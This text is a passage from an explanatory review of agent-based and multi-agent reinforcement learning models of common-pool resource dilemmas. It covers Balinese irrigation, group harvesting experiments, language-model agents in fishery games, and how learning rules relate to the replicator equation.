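Harvests are even weaker evidence of how farmers choose schedules. When simulated farmers copied the most common schedule among their neighbours, harvests rose about as quickly as when they copied the most successful one. Copying a random neighbour led to worse harvests. Researchers therefore cannot tell from rising yields whether farmers are copying success or conforming, which requires no information about anyone's harvest. Real subaks follow neither rule strictly, since they choose schedules by consensus after long discussions.

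Lansing told the Santa Fe Institute that water temple networks emerged almost inevitably in repeated simulations. But *Coordination in Irrigation Systems* (Janssen, 2007) reanalysed the original model and found that its ability to self-organise was sensitive to pest behaviour and to how subaks make decisions. Janssen and Anderies then compared subaks that imitate others with subaks that decide each month whether to plant, using thresholds for available water and nearby pests. They also varied the number of links along which pests could travel between subaks.

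Imitators did best with the original network. But when Janssen and Anderies added links, imitators synchronised over too large an area and ran short of water. Subaks that used thresholds did better than imitators on other networks. Janssen and Anderies conclude that the success of imitation might be an artefact of Bali's particular ecological system.

Historical events also show the effect of coordination, without relying on a simulation. In the 1970s the government required farmers to plant new high-yielding rice as often as possible, which ended the coordinated schedules. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in southern Bali. Harvests rose at first, but within two years officials reported chaos in water scheduling and exploding pest populations, and in some areas pests later destroyed almost the entire crop. Harvests began to recover only when farmers returned to synchronised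 planting. This is strong evidence that coordination matters, but the new varieties were also more vulnerable to pests, so the loss of coordination may not explain all the damage. The recovery is also not evidence that farmers coordinate by copying their neighbours.

### Groups that cooperate and still misjudge the harvest

The Balinese farmers in these models know what they harvested, but they don't need to understand how the ecosystem works. *Cooperation Is Not Enough* (Schill, Wijermans and colleagues, 2016) studies a case where that understanding is the main difficulty. It starts from laboratory experiments in which groups of four shared a simulated resource for 14 rounds. Participants could talk face to face, but each decided privately how much to take.

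The stock started at its maximum of 50 units and regrew fastest, by 9 units a round, when the group left between 25 and 29 units. The best plan was to take 25 units in the first round and 9 in every round after that. Nine of the 19 groups cooperated, meaning they made agreements, kept to them and shared equally, but none of the 19 managed the stock optimally throughout. The experimenters had explained how the stock regrew, but some of the cooperative groups still took too much and others too little.

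To explain this, Schill and colleagues built a model called AgentEx. Each agent has a belief about the best stock size, a level of confidence in that belief, a probability of speaking up, a level of trust in the others, and either a preference for equal shares or none. In each round:

1. Agents who speak up state the stock size they think is best. The group's target is the average of these, with more weight on the views of confident agents.
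2. Agents may move their own belief towards the target. Those with less confidence are more likely to do so.
3. Each agent works out its share of the agreed harvest and what it would take by its own judgement. If the agreement allows less, agents who prefer equal shares keep to it if their trust is high, and the others follow their own judgement.
4. The stock regrows. If it is the size an agent expected, confidence and trust rise. If it is smaller, both fall, because the agent can't tell whether it misunderstood the resource or somebody cheated. If it is larger, only confidence falls.

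The averaging rule alone can produce very different agreements from the same knowledge. Suppose one agent correctly believes that the best stock is 27 and the other three believe it is 15, and give confident agents a weight of 0.8 and unsure ones a weight of 0.2. The first target then depends on who speaks:

| Who speaks | Target stock |
|---|---|
| Only the informed agent | 27 |
| The informed agent, confident, and one uninformed agent, unsure | 24.6 |
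| The informed agent and one uninformed agent, both confident | 21 |
| The informed agent, unsure, and one uninformed agent, confident | 17.4 |

The simulations followed the same order. One confident, informed agent could bring a group close to the best harvest, as long as the others were unsure enough to change their minds. A confident but mistaken agent could cancel out this benefit.

Agents can also grow more confident in a bad target. Because they understand how the resource regrows, they predict the stock correctly even when they are taking too much. This raises their confidence, although the harvest is worse than it could be. In a group of four agents who were all uninformed and unsure, this made overuse inevitable.

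AgentEx reproduced both cooperative and non-cooperative groups, including cooperative groups that overused, underused or optimally used the resource. This was a fairly easy test, because Schill and colleagues ran 6,480 combinations of starting values and looked for the right kinds of outcome rather than exact numbers. They also based several assumptions, such as the greater influence of confident speakers, on notes from the same experiments. The match shows that their explanation could be true, and they call it one possible explanation. The experiments alone show that cooperative groups don't always use a resource sustainably, so a modeller who measures only cooperation could count a failing fishery as a success.

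### The charge of too many parameters

Barfuss and colleagues repeat a common criticism of agent-based models, "garbage-in-garbage-out". Modellers can easily include too many free parameters, and their rules may not be based on either a principle or data. For example, the conditional cooperation rule above has a tolerance, a condition and a memory of 100 steps. If all three can differ between five agents, the modeller has 15 numbers to adjust and could probably obtain almost any amount of cleaning.

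Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the article, also work on the learning approach at Google DeepMind. The article acknowledges that MARL simulations often have many free parameters too, so the criticism is a reason to prefer MARL only if its parameters are fewer or easier to justify.

Agent-based modellers have responded partly by standardising how they describe their models. The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) sets out what a description should contain and in what order, and an extended version, ODD+D, covers human decisions. Schill and colleagues used ODD+D and published their code. Full descriptions and public code help outsiders find errors and arbitrary assumptions, although documenting an assumption doesn't make it less arbitrary. Janssen's public version of the Bali model, *Lansing-Kremer model of the Balinese irrigation system* (2014), includes bug fixes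 from a philosopher at another university.

A modeller can often tune a model to fit one pattern, but the same parameter values may not fit another, so matching several patterns at once constrains the parameters more. A match is more convincing when the patterns are more demanding. The Bali grid model matched both patch sizes and the decline of similarity with distance, but only in a narrow range of parameter values. The test for AgentEx was less demanding, because the model had to produce three broad kinds of outcome somewhere among thousands of combinations.

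Researchers can also use experiments and fieldwork to set some parameters in advance. *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity* sorts participants in commons experiments into free-riders, conditional cooperators and neutral cooperators. Models with simple versions of these types, in the proportions found in the data, reproduced the experimental results. Klein, Barbier and Watson (2017), in *The dual impact of ecology and management on social incentives*, used interviews with fishermen to design a model of when they benefit from sharing information. Other researchers have used irrigation experiments to compare theories of behaviour.

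Vedder, Rakowski and colleagues reviewed 50 models in *Building bridges between ecological and economic agent-based models of agriculture* and found that 35 used real social or economic data, 17 used real ecological data and nine used no real data. Even the 35 models with social or economic data may not have well-founded decision rules, since data on prices and farm sizes are weak evidence of how a farmer decides.

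Janssen and Anderies replaced the decision rule to see whether the conclusion still held. This may be the most informative check, because it tests the assumption that matters most. It is also fairly easy to do in a theory-driven model because the rule is a separate, readable piece of the program.

### Agents driven by language models

A newer kind of agent uses a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text, instead of a written rule. The modeller describes the situation in words, and the simulation converts the model's output into an action. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation of this kind in which agents share a resource.

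In GovSim's fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. The agents can catch a total of 50 tons from a full lake every month indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, and the same catch the next month leaves 20.

Most of the language models that Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attribute most failures to the models being unable to work out how a catch would affect the group in the long term, which resembles the problem Schill and colleagues found in people. Communication between agents helped sustain the resource, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone took the same amount.

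However, better reasoning does not necessarily lead to more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game in which they could choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often struggled to cooperate, while some conventional models cooperated consistently. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the reported success rates apply only to the models tested.

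Training gives these agents a broad store of human ideas and the language to negotiate. They can propose a quota, appeal to fairness or explain why a catch is too large without the modeller having written a rule for it. In AgentEx, by contrast, negotiation is a weighted average. A reinforcement learning agent that starts from scratch has no concept of a quota and would have to learn equivalent behaviour from reward.

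The same store of ideas makes the results harder to interpret. The training text almost certainly includes accounts of the tragedy of the commons and how to avoid it, so an agent that proposes a quota may be repeating a known solution rather than finding one. The modeller also can't list the agent's assumptions about behaviour, or remove one to see what changes. The prompt is easy to edit, but the GovSim experiment showed that adding a single consideration to it can change whether the fish survive.

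## Multi-agent reinforcement learning: behaviour found by trial and error

A MARL agent starts by acting at random and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought it more reward. It therefore usually can't behave sensibly from the first step of a simulation, whereas agents that follow written rules or use a language model can.

### The world as a Markov game

A Markov game has five parts. Clean Up is partially observable, meaning that each player sees only some of the current state. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used for their artificial agents, the parts are:

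| Part | Symbol | In Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The positions of all players, apples and pollution |
| Observation | $o_i$ | Player $i$'s view of the squares around it, plus a measure of how much the players in view have recently cleaned |
| Action | $a_i$ | One small act, such as a step, a turn or a single use of the cleaning tool |
| Transition | $\mathcal{T}(s, a_1, \dots, a_5)$ | The probability of each possible next state, as players move, pollution builds up and apples regrow |
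| Reward | $r_i$ | Points for eating apples, minus 1 for fining another player and minus 50 for receiving a fine |

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the players' actions. A payoff table is the special case with a single state, so the players' actions in one round cannot change the payoff for each combination of actions in the next.

Rewards come from physical events, so the program doesn't label any action "cooperate" or "defect". Cleaning itself earns no reward. An agent that cleans benefits only if apples regrow and it reaches some of them before the other agents do.

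Hughes and colleagues therefore had to use recorded play to check whether the world contains a social dilemma, because the rules alone don't show this. In a social dilemma, players who clean more than their group's average should earn less, while groups that clean more should earn more.

### How one agent learns

An agent's policy is its mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its next actions. Hughes and colleagues use a neural network for this, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. It converts the pixels in the agent's view into a probability for each action. It includes a memory, which helps because an agent in the orchard may not be able to see the river. A second output estimates the agent's future reward:

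$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events and the other players' possible actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the value to the agent of a reward one step later as a fraction of the same reward now. Hughes and colleagues set it to 0.99. An apple eaten 33 steps from now, about the time one takes to regrow beside a clean river, counts as 0.72 of an apple eaten immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9 it would count as only 0.03, and the agent would have almost no reason to wait for apples to regrow.

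The network learns by an actor-critic method, in which the policy is the actor and the estimate of future reward is the critic. After each action, the method calculates the advantage, which Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, describe as how much better the action went than expected. In its simplest form, it is

$$A = r + \gamma V(o') - V(o)$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are what the agent observes before and after acting. If the advantage is positive, the method adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in similar situations. If it is negative, the action becomes less likely. The method also moves the critic's estimate for $o$ towards $r + \gamma V(o')$, so that its predictions improve.

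As an invented example, suppose the critic's estimate for the agent's current position is 5. The agent steps onto an apple and earns 1, and the estimate for its new position is 4.6. The advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 4.6 − 5, or about 0.55. If the agent had eight equally likely actions and the update changed their scores directly with a step size of 0.1, the probability of taking that step again would rise from 12.5% to about 13.1%. Learning consists of a huge number of these small changes. Hughes and colleagues trained each agent on 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes.

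Cleaning earns no immediate reward, so it has a positive advantage only if the critic's estimate rises. If the estimate rises from 5 to 5.2, the advantage is 0.99 × 5.2 − 5, or about 0.15. But the critic has to learn from experience that a cleaner river leads to more apples. Early in training, a little cleaning brings back only a few apples, and they may appear much later.

### Learning while others learn

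In independent learning, each agent has its own network and learns from its own experience, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that this environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Suppose one agent cleans reliably and a second learns to stay in the orchard. If the first then learns to do the same, the second agent's estimates of future reward become too high, and its policy no longer suits the group.

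When an agent learns alone in a fixed environment, its rewards usually rise with practice. In a group, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, and its rewards may fall. Leibo and colleagues consider this changing environment realistic, since people also have to adapt to others who are adapting. They describe independent learning as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about how others learn.

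Some modellers instead give all agents the same network, which is known as parameter sharing. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *SocialJax*, a set of fast test environments for social dilemmas, that sharing speeds up training, while separate networks keep agents from converging on uniform conventions. Hertz and colleagues note that sharing can also change how a model should be interpreted. An agent with its own network learns to clean through its own attempts, whereas agents with a shared network all gain the skill at once, including those that have never been near the river. Agents that share a network can still act differently because they see different things, but the model is closer to one learner controlling five agents than to five people learning separately.

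### Cooperation as a sequence of actions

Researchers began to apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with several layers, to social dilemmas in about 2016 and 2017. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation is a property of a policy, carried out through many small actions, rather than a single act as in a payoff table. An agent must therefore learn how to cooperate while also learning whether cooperating increases its reward.

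"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" (Leibo et al., 2017) introduces two games, each played by two learning agents. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a rival for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to leave more apples for the shooter. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when a removed rival stayed away for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture brings a larger reward if both are close by.

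To compare these games with payoff tables, Leibo and colleagues sorted learned policies into cooperative and defecting types. In Gathering, the cooperative policies came from settings where agents rarely fired, and the defecting policies from settings where they fired often. The researchers then had policies of both types play each other and entered the average rewards in a table. Both games could produce a prisoner's dilemma, so a modeller with only the tables might expect similar behaviour in both.

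But giving the agents larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, whether or not it is cooperative.

Agents that gave more weight to future reward defected more in both games, so patience doesn't always favour cooperation. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Leibo and colleagues limit their conclusions to behaviour that arises from habit rather than conscious deliberation. Their results are strong evidence that difficulty affects what these agents learn, but weaker evidence about people, who can discuss a plan before trying it.

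### A commons that collapses and recovers

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, applied the same approach to an orchard without a river. Whether an apple regrows depends on how many others remain nearby:

| Apples within a distance of two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if this number stays the same |
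|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

If agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. They can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for any agent.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. When a group learned together on a larger map, its behaviour went through three phases:

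1. For about 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. Agents learned to find dense patches and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit.
2. They then became so good at harvesting that the apples could not recover. At the worst point, the orchard was bare about halfway through each episode, and agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
3. From about episode 1,500, the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. Agents had discovered that removing a rival left more apples for them, and they used the beam more and more. With some agents always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at once and the apples survived.

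The second phase shows how individual improvement can ruin a shared resource. The recovery came from agents excluding competitors, as *Gossip Agents* (2026) notes in its summary of this work, rather than from restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the end of an episode. The agents learned to use the beam themselves, but the recovery depended on the modellers having provided it.

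In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably inside it and collected more apples than they did. The others exhausted the apples on most of the rest of the map.

Perolat and colleagues then let all twelve agents fire and added walls that divided the map into regions. Inequality rose when each region had a single entrance, which made it easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. If the regions were equally productive, the others eventually caught up, but if one region was richer, they never did. Early learners had no such advantage on maps with several entrances to each region or no walls.

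Perolat and colleagues compare these territories with those in real fisheries. But the agents reach their arrangement by force, whereas the fishers of Alanya agreed on theirs. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials, but suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough.

The recovery also fell short of the best possible outcome and left the agents in a social dilemma over the use of the beam. Late in training, an agent earned more with a policy that fired the beam than with one that did not, whatever the others did. But the average harvest would have been highest if seven agents had not fired.

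### Where self-interested learners get stuck

Later work suggests the recovery is fragile. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the phases with deep Q-networks, the kind of algorithm Perolat and colleagues had used. They then switched to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The PPO agents overharvested and never recovered, regardless of training time or the settings tried.

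Caftory and colleagues suggest that this happens because PPO learns only from recent behaviour, so once every agent overharvests, none of them experiences a full orchard. A deep Q-network also learns from a store of older experience. They did not establish that this is the cause. But the resource recovered under one algorithm and stayed depleted under another, with the same kind of orchard and the same reward for eating, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats such a model as a prediction. García and Traulsen warn that results can depend on tuning settings unrelated to the situation, and their warning applies equally to the choice of algorithm.

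Mohamed and colleagues found similar failures in three games, using independent PPO agents and eight training runs that they had not used for tuning. In Clean Up, five agents rewarded only for their own gains rarely cleaned. In a harvesting game, seven such agents overharvested. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at once to open a door. Each agent that pulls it loses 1, and each agent at the door earns 10. The group could earn 17 if three agents pulled the lever and two escaped, but self-interested agents never learned to pull it and earned nothing. Adding a concern for others to the reward could restore cooperation in all three games.

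These failures fit the general pattern that Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, but they can have different causes. In Escape Room, pulling the lever benefits only others, so a self-interested agent is right not to pull it. The cause is less clear in Clean Up. In the experiment with people, someone whose companions all ate did better by cleaning than by joining them. If the same is true under the artificial agents' settings, those agents are also failing to discover behaviour that would benefit them. A modeller therefore can't conclude from a polluted river alone that cleaning wouldn't benefit the agent that does it.

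Agents can also begin by cooperating and then learn to stop. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) placed language-model agents in an open-ended version of Clean Up, where they kept notes from one trial to the next. The models were already trained, and many agents cleaned actively at first. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning, but four other models, including GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cleaned less in later trials and received less reward. After a successful trial, some agents noted that they could rely on others to clean. They saw only their own rewards from apples, so they may have overlooked how much those rewards depended on the group's cleaning.

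A learning method can avoid the problem by ruling out free-riding. *Kant-Q* (2026) applies Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, to the GovSim fishery. It learns a single action for all five agents, so none can take more while the others hold back. The lake survived all 12 months and each agent caught 120 tons, or 10 tons a month, the most that a full lake can sustain. This shows that learning agents can find the sustainable catch, but not that self-interested ones would choose it.

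*Kant-Q* also reports a less even outcome, in which the lake survived and the average catch was 113 tons, but agents took more than a sustainable share in 16% of cases. The equality score, which is one minus the Gini coefficient, was 0.70. A score of 1 means everyone has the same amount, and a score near 0 means one person has almost everything. A resource can therefore survive even when some users take too much and others get less than their share.

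### A learned planner for a networked commons

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to search for rules that change the payoff from cooperation. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a single planner to divide shared resources among 50 simulated individuals. The individuals copy their neighbours by the Fermi rule instead of using reinforcement learning, so the model combines a learning planner with an evolutionary game.

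Each individual has about four neighbours on average and sits at the centre of a local pool. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools, while defectors contribute nothing. Each pool then grows by 50%, up to a limit, and the planner decides how to divide it among the individual at its centre and that individual's neighbours. Oin and colleagues call this a common-pool resource game, but cooperating here means contributing, as in a public goods game.

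Suppose everyone has four neighbours and starts with 20 units. A cooperator contributes 12.5 of them, 2.5 to each of five pools. If three of the five people in a pool cooperate, their contributions total 7.5 and grow to 11.25. Equal division gives everyone 2.25, so cooperators get back less than the 2.5 they contributed, while defectors gain 2.25. Dividing the pool in proportion to contributions gives each cooperator 3.75 and defectors nothing.

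Proportional division rewards cooperation, but it creates a poverty trap. Everyone uses up some resources at each step, and a person with four neighbours needs at least 5 units to cooperate. A defector who starts with 20 and receives nothing has about 2 left after four steps and can never cooperate again.

In simulations of 20,000 steps, equal division reduced cooperation to almost zero. Proportional division kept it at about 50%, with a high Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few individuals have many connections, the learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. These runs lasted only 200 steps and used networks from the planner's training, so the comparison favours the planner.

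The planner's reward was the population's average resources, which it could increase by keeping people willing and able to contribute. It learned by an actor-critic method, and early in training Oin and colleagues had it imitate three hand-written rules: equal division, proportional division, and a rule from earlier research that shifts between them according to the state of the pool. Cooperation exceeded 90% in seven of eight training runs. Without rules to imitate, the planner never reached that level, and cooperation averaged 5%. It also failed in all eight runs when it could imitate only equal and proportional division, so its success depended heavily on the rule from earlier research.

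Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner's decisions with a simpler rule. It mixes equal division, proportional division and giving resources to the person at the centre of the pool. The mix depends on how many connections that person has and how rich the local group is:

- For people with few connections, the central person sometimes keeps more, which helps them remain able to cooperate.
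- For people with a moderate number of connections, contributions mostly determine the shares, with some equal division when resources are low.
- For the best-connected people, division becomes more equal when the local group is rich.

The researchers tested both the planner and the simpler rule for 20,000 steps on newly generated networks. The simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four types of network. On networks with a few highly connected individuals, the Gini coefficient under this rule was 0.28, about the same as if everyone had cooperated and divided each pool equally. On two of the four types, the planner raised cooperation at first, but cooperation later declined and inequality rose sharply.

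## How imitation and reinforcement are related, and where they diverge

An imitator has to see what others do and earn, whereas a reinforcement learner needs only its own rewards. Even so, *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proved that a very simple form of reinforcement learning leads to the replicator equation, which also describes imitation in a large population. This result is directly relevant to the claim by Hughes and colleagues that evolutionary game theory has no process resembling individual trial and error.

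### Cross learning and the replicator equation

The proof concerns a rule called Cross learning, a version of a theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s. The learner has a probability for each action and adjusts these probabilities after every round:

1. It chooses an action at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. It receives a payoff $r$ on a scale from 0 to 1.
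3. The probability $x$ of the chosen action rises by $\alpha r(1-x)$, where $\alpha$ is a small number called the step size.
4. The probability of every other action falls by $\alpha r$ times its current value, so the total remains 1.

Suppose a learner has two actions, each with a probability of 50%. The worse action has a payoff of 0.3, the better one has a payoff of 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. Choosing the worse action raises its probability by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.015. Choosing the better action lowers the worse one's probability by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. Each happens half the time, so the worse action's probability falls by 0.005 per round on average.

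The learner never compares the two actions. Each time it tries an action, it becomes more likely to repeat it, even if it is the worse of the two, but the increase is larger for the better action.

The same calculation works for any number of actions. Let $r_i$ be the average payoff of action $i$ and $x_i$ its probability. The learner chooses action $i$ with probability $x_i$, and chooses each other action $j$ with probability $x_j$, so the average change in $x_i$ is

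$$x_i \cdot \alpha r_i (1 - x_i) - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \cdot \alpha r_j x_i = \alpha x_i \left(r_i - \sum_j x_j r_j\right)$$

The sum on the right is the learner's average payoff over all its actions. An action's probability therefore grows in proportion to its current value and to how far the action's payoff exceeds the average. This is the replicator equation, with $\alpha$ setting the speed.

Payoffs in the earlier public goods game range from −0.4 to 2.4, so a modeller has to rescale them to between 0 and 1 for Cross learning. With the rescaled payoffs and a step size of 0.1, Cross learners who start by cooperating 90% of the time take about 308 rounds to fall to 10%. Fontanari's imitators follow the same curve in about 31 rounds.

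### One learner as a population

The two interpretations of the equation correspond as follows:

| Population of imitators | One Cross learner |
|---|---|
| Share of people who use a strategy | Probability of choosing an action |
| People copy those who earn more | The learner repeats what has paid |
| Rare strategies spread slowly because few people meet anyone using them | Rare actions gain slowly because the learner seldom tries them |
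| A strategy that nobody uses cannot spread | An action with probability zero never returns |

If 70% of a population cooperates, 70% of the people may always cooperate while the rest never do. A single learner with a 70% cooperation rate cooperates in 70% of rounds. Records of each individual's choices would distinguish the two cases, but the overall rate would not.

When several learners play one another, each corresponds to a separate population, and this can change the outcome. As an illustration, treat the apple counts from the Clean Up experiment as payoffs in a game between two players. A player who cleans gets 372 if the other also cleans and 150 if the other eats. A player who eats gets 466 or 110. If the other player cleans with probability $y$, the advantage of cleaning over eating is

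$$y(372 - 466) + (1 - y)(150 - 110) = 40 - 134y$$

In a single population, cleaning spreads when fewer than about 30% clean and declines when more do, so the population settles at about 30%. If two separate learners start by cleaning 40% and 20% of the time, the first gains by cleaning more, because the other cleans less than 30% of the time, and the second gains by cleaning less. They move further apart until one always cleans and the other always eats. The average payoff rises from 216 in the mixed population to 308, but the cleaner gets 150 and the eater gets 466.

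### Limits of the theorem

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which the learner's path approaches the solution of the replicator equation. The step size must shrink to zero, and the period must be fixed and finite. Each condition excludes cases that matter in practice.

When learners take small steps, their probabilities barely change between rounds, so luck averages out. With larger steps, rules that all approach the replicator equation as steps shrink can behave very differently. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compared a biological model, a form of imitation and a learning algorithm, and found drastic differences even in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

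The restriction to finite time matters because a Cross learner can get stuck. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that the learner's action probabilities stop changing once one of them reaches 0 or 1. In the extreme case where the step size and payoff are both 1, the learner repeats its first action forever, regardless of the alternative's payoff.

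The theorem also assumes that payoffs depend only on the players' current actions. A Cross learner in Clean Up would therefore not learn to clean. Cleaning brings no immediate payoff, so it leaves the learner's action probabilities unchanged, while eating an apple makes eating more likely.

An earlier working paper by Börgers and Sarin considers cases where the replicator equation alone does not describe learning. In these cases, learning also involves "probability matching", a tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often they succeed.

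### Memory, foresight and exploration in Q-learning

Q-learning can reward an action for what it leads to. The learner keeps a table of estimates, in which $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted future reward it expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the new state. The last term is the highest estimate for any action in that state.

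Suppose an agent beside a polluted river estimates the value of cleaning at 4. It cleans and earns nothing, but reaches a state where it values its best action at 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, its estimate for cleaning rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.05, even though cleaning brought no reward.

The learning rate $\alpha$ also determines how long the learner remembers. When $\alpha = 0.1$, the newest experience makes up 10% of the estimate, and each update reduces the weight of older ones by a tenth. When $\alpha = 1$, the estimate depends only on the latest experience.

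A learner that always chose the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so it needs to explore. It can choose at random in a small fraction of rounds, such as 1%. Alternatively, it can choose better-looking actions more often without completely excluding the others. With two actions, the usual formula for this is

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_C - Q_D)/\tau}}$$

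The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the learner explores. The learner's choice rule is the Fermi rule with $1/\tau$ in place of $b$, but it compares two of the learner's own estimates rather than two people's payoffs.

For a Q-learner of this kind without states, Garrido-Merchán gives an equation for small steps. With two actions it simplifies to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[\frac{\pi_C - \pi_D}{\tau} - \ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right]$$

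The payoff difference moves the learner towards the better action, as in the replicator equation, and the logarithm moves it back towards choosing each action half the time. In the public goods game, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, a learner with a temperature of 0.2 settles at about 12% cooperation instead of zero. The equation is exact only for a version of Q-learning that updates every action's estimate equally often. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the action it takes, so its estimates for rare actions can become outdated.

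The logarithm can also represent forgetting. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derives a similar equation from learners who gradually lose their memory of past rewards. With perfect memory and equal sensitivity to rewards, it reduces to the replicator equation. A modeller who observes a learner still cooperating in 12% of rounds therefore can't tell from that number alone whether it is exploring or forgetting.

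Evolutionary game theory can describe several kinds of learner, but the modeller has to choose the right equation, because some kinds of memory lead to a different one. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, designed learners that store recent rewards and compare each action's average with the overall average. With a long memory and very small steps, these learners follow the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation, in which a successful action can grow quickly even if it is rare. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 steps, this equation adapted to each change much faster than averages based on the replicator equation did.

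### Equations for games with states

*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) extended these equations to Markov games, so each learner has a separate mix of actions for each state. If the river in Clean Up had only two states, clean and polluted, five learners would have ten mixes between them.

In the derivation, agents keep their behaviour fixed for a batch of interactions, then all update it using the average of what they experienced. As the batch becomes infinitely large, random variation averages out, and the equations give the exact change in each agent's behaviour. Unlike in Cross learning, this change also depends on the estimated value of the states that an action leads to. The method covers Q-learning, actor-critic learning and SARSA, which differs from Q-learning by using the agent's actual next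 action instead of the best one.

In games with two agents, two actions and two states, Barfuss and colleagues found that behaviour could settle down, cycle or become chaotic. With these equations, a modeller can trace such patterns without running thousands of noisy simulations. But the equations assume that agents can see the whole state and that no state is permanent, so they can't represent a fishery that never recovers from collapse. Assuming infinite batches also removes noise that might matter, since earlier studies of games without states found that it could produce lasting oscillations.

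A graph of rewards may not show that strategies are cycling. Garrido-Merchán notes that in rock-paper-scissors, under the replicator equation, the probabilities of the three actions cycle indefinitely while the average reward stays at zero. A MARL modeller who saw only the flat reward curve might conclude that learning had finished.

### Imitation and Q-learning on a grid

Simulations can compare update rules in settings too complicated for a simple equation. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues reports that Q-learners cooperate in less favourable public goods games than imitators do. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the source of this evidence, simulated 10,000 players on a square grid.

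Each player formed a group with the four nearest neighbours, and a contribution cost 1. Contributing benefits a player in that round only if the multiplier exceeds 5. The researchers raised the multiplier until cooperation appeared:

| Update rule | Multiplier at which cooperation appears |
|---|---|
| Fermi imitation | 4.59 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 |
| Q-learning, with the option to sit out for a payoff of 1 | 2.02 |

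The mechanisms also differed. Cooperators survived in clusters among the imitators but were scattered over the grid among the Q-learners. If the multiplier is 3.3 and one of a player's four neighbours cooperates, the player earns 0.66 by defecting and 0.32 by cooperating. But if defecting leads that neighbour to defect too, the player then earns nothing by defecting and −0.34 by cooperating alone. Q-learners that valued future rewards therefore sometimes cooperated to avoid ending up among defectors.

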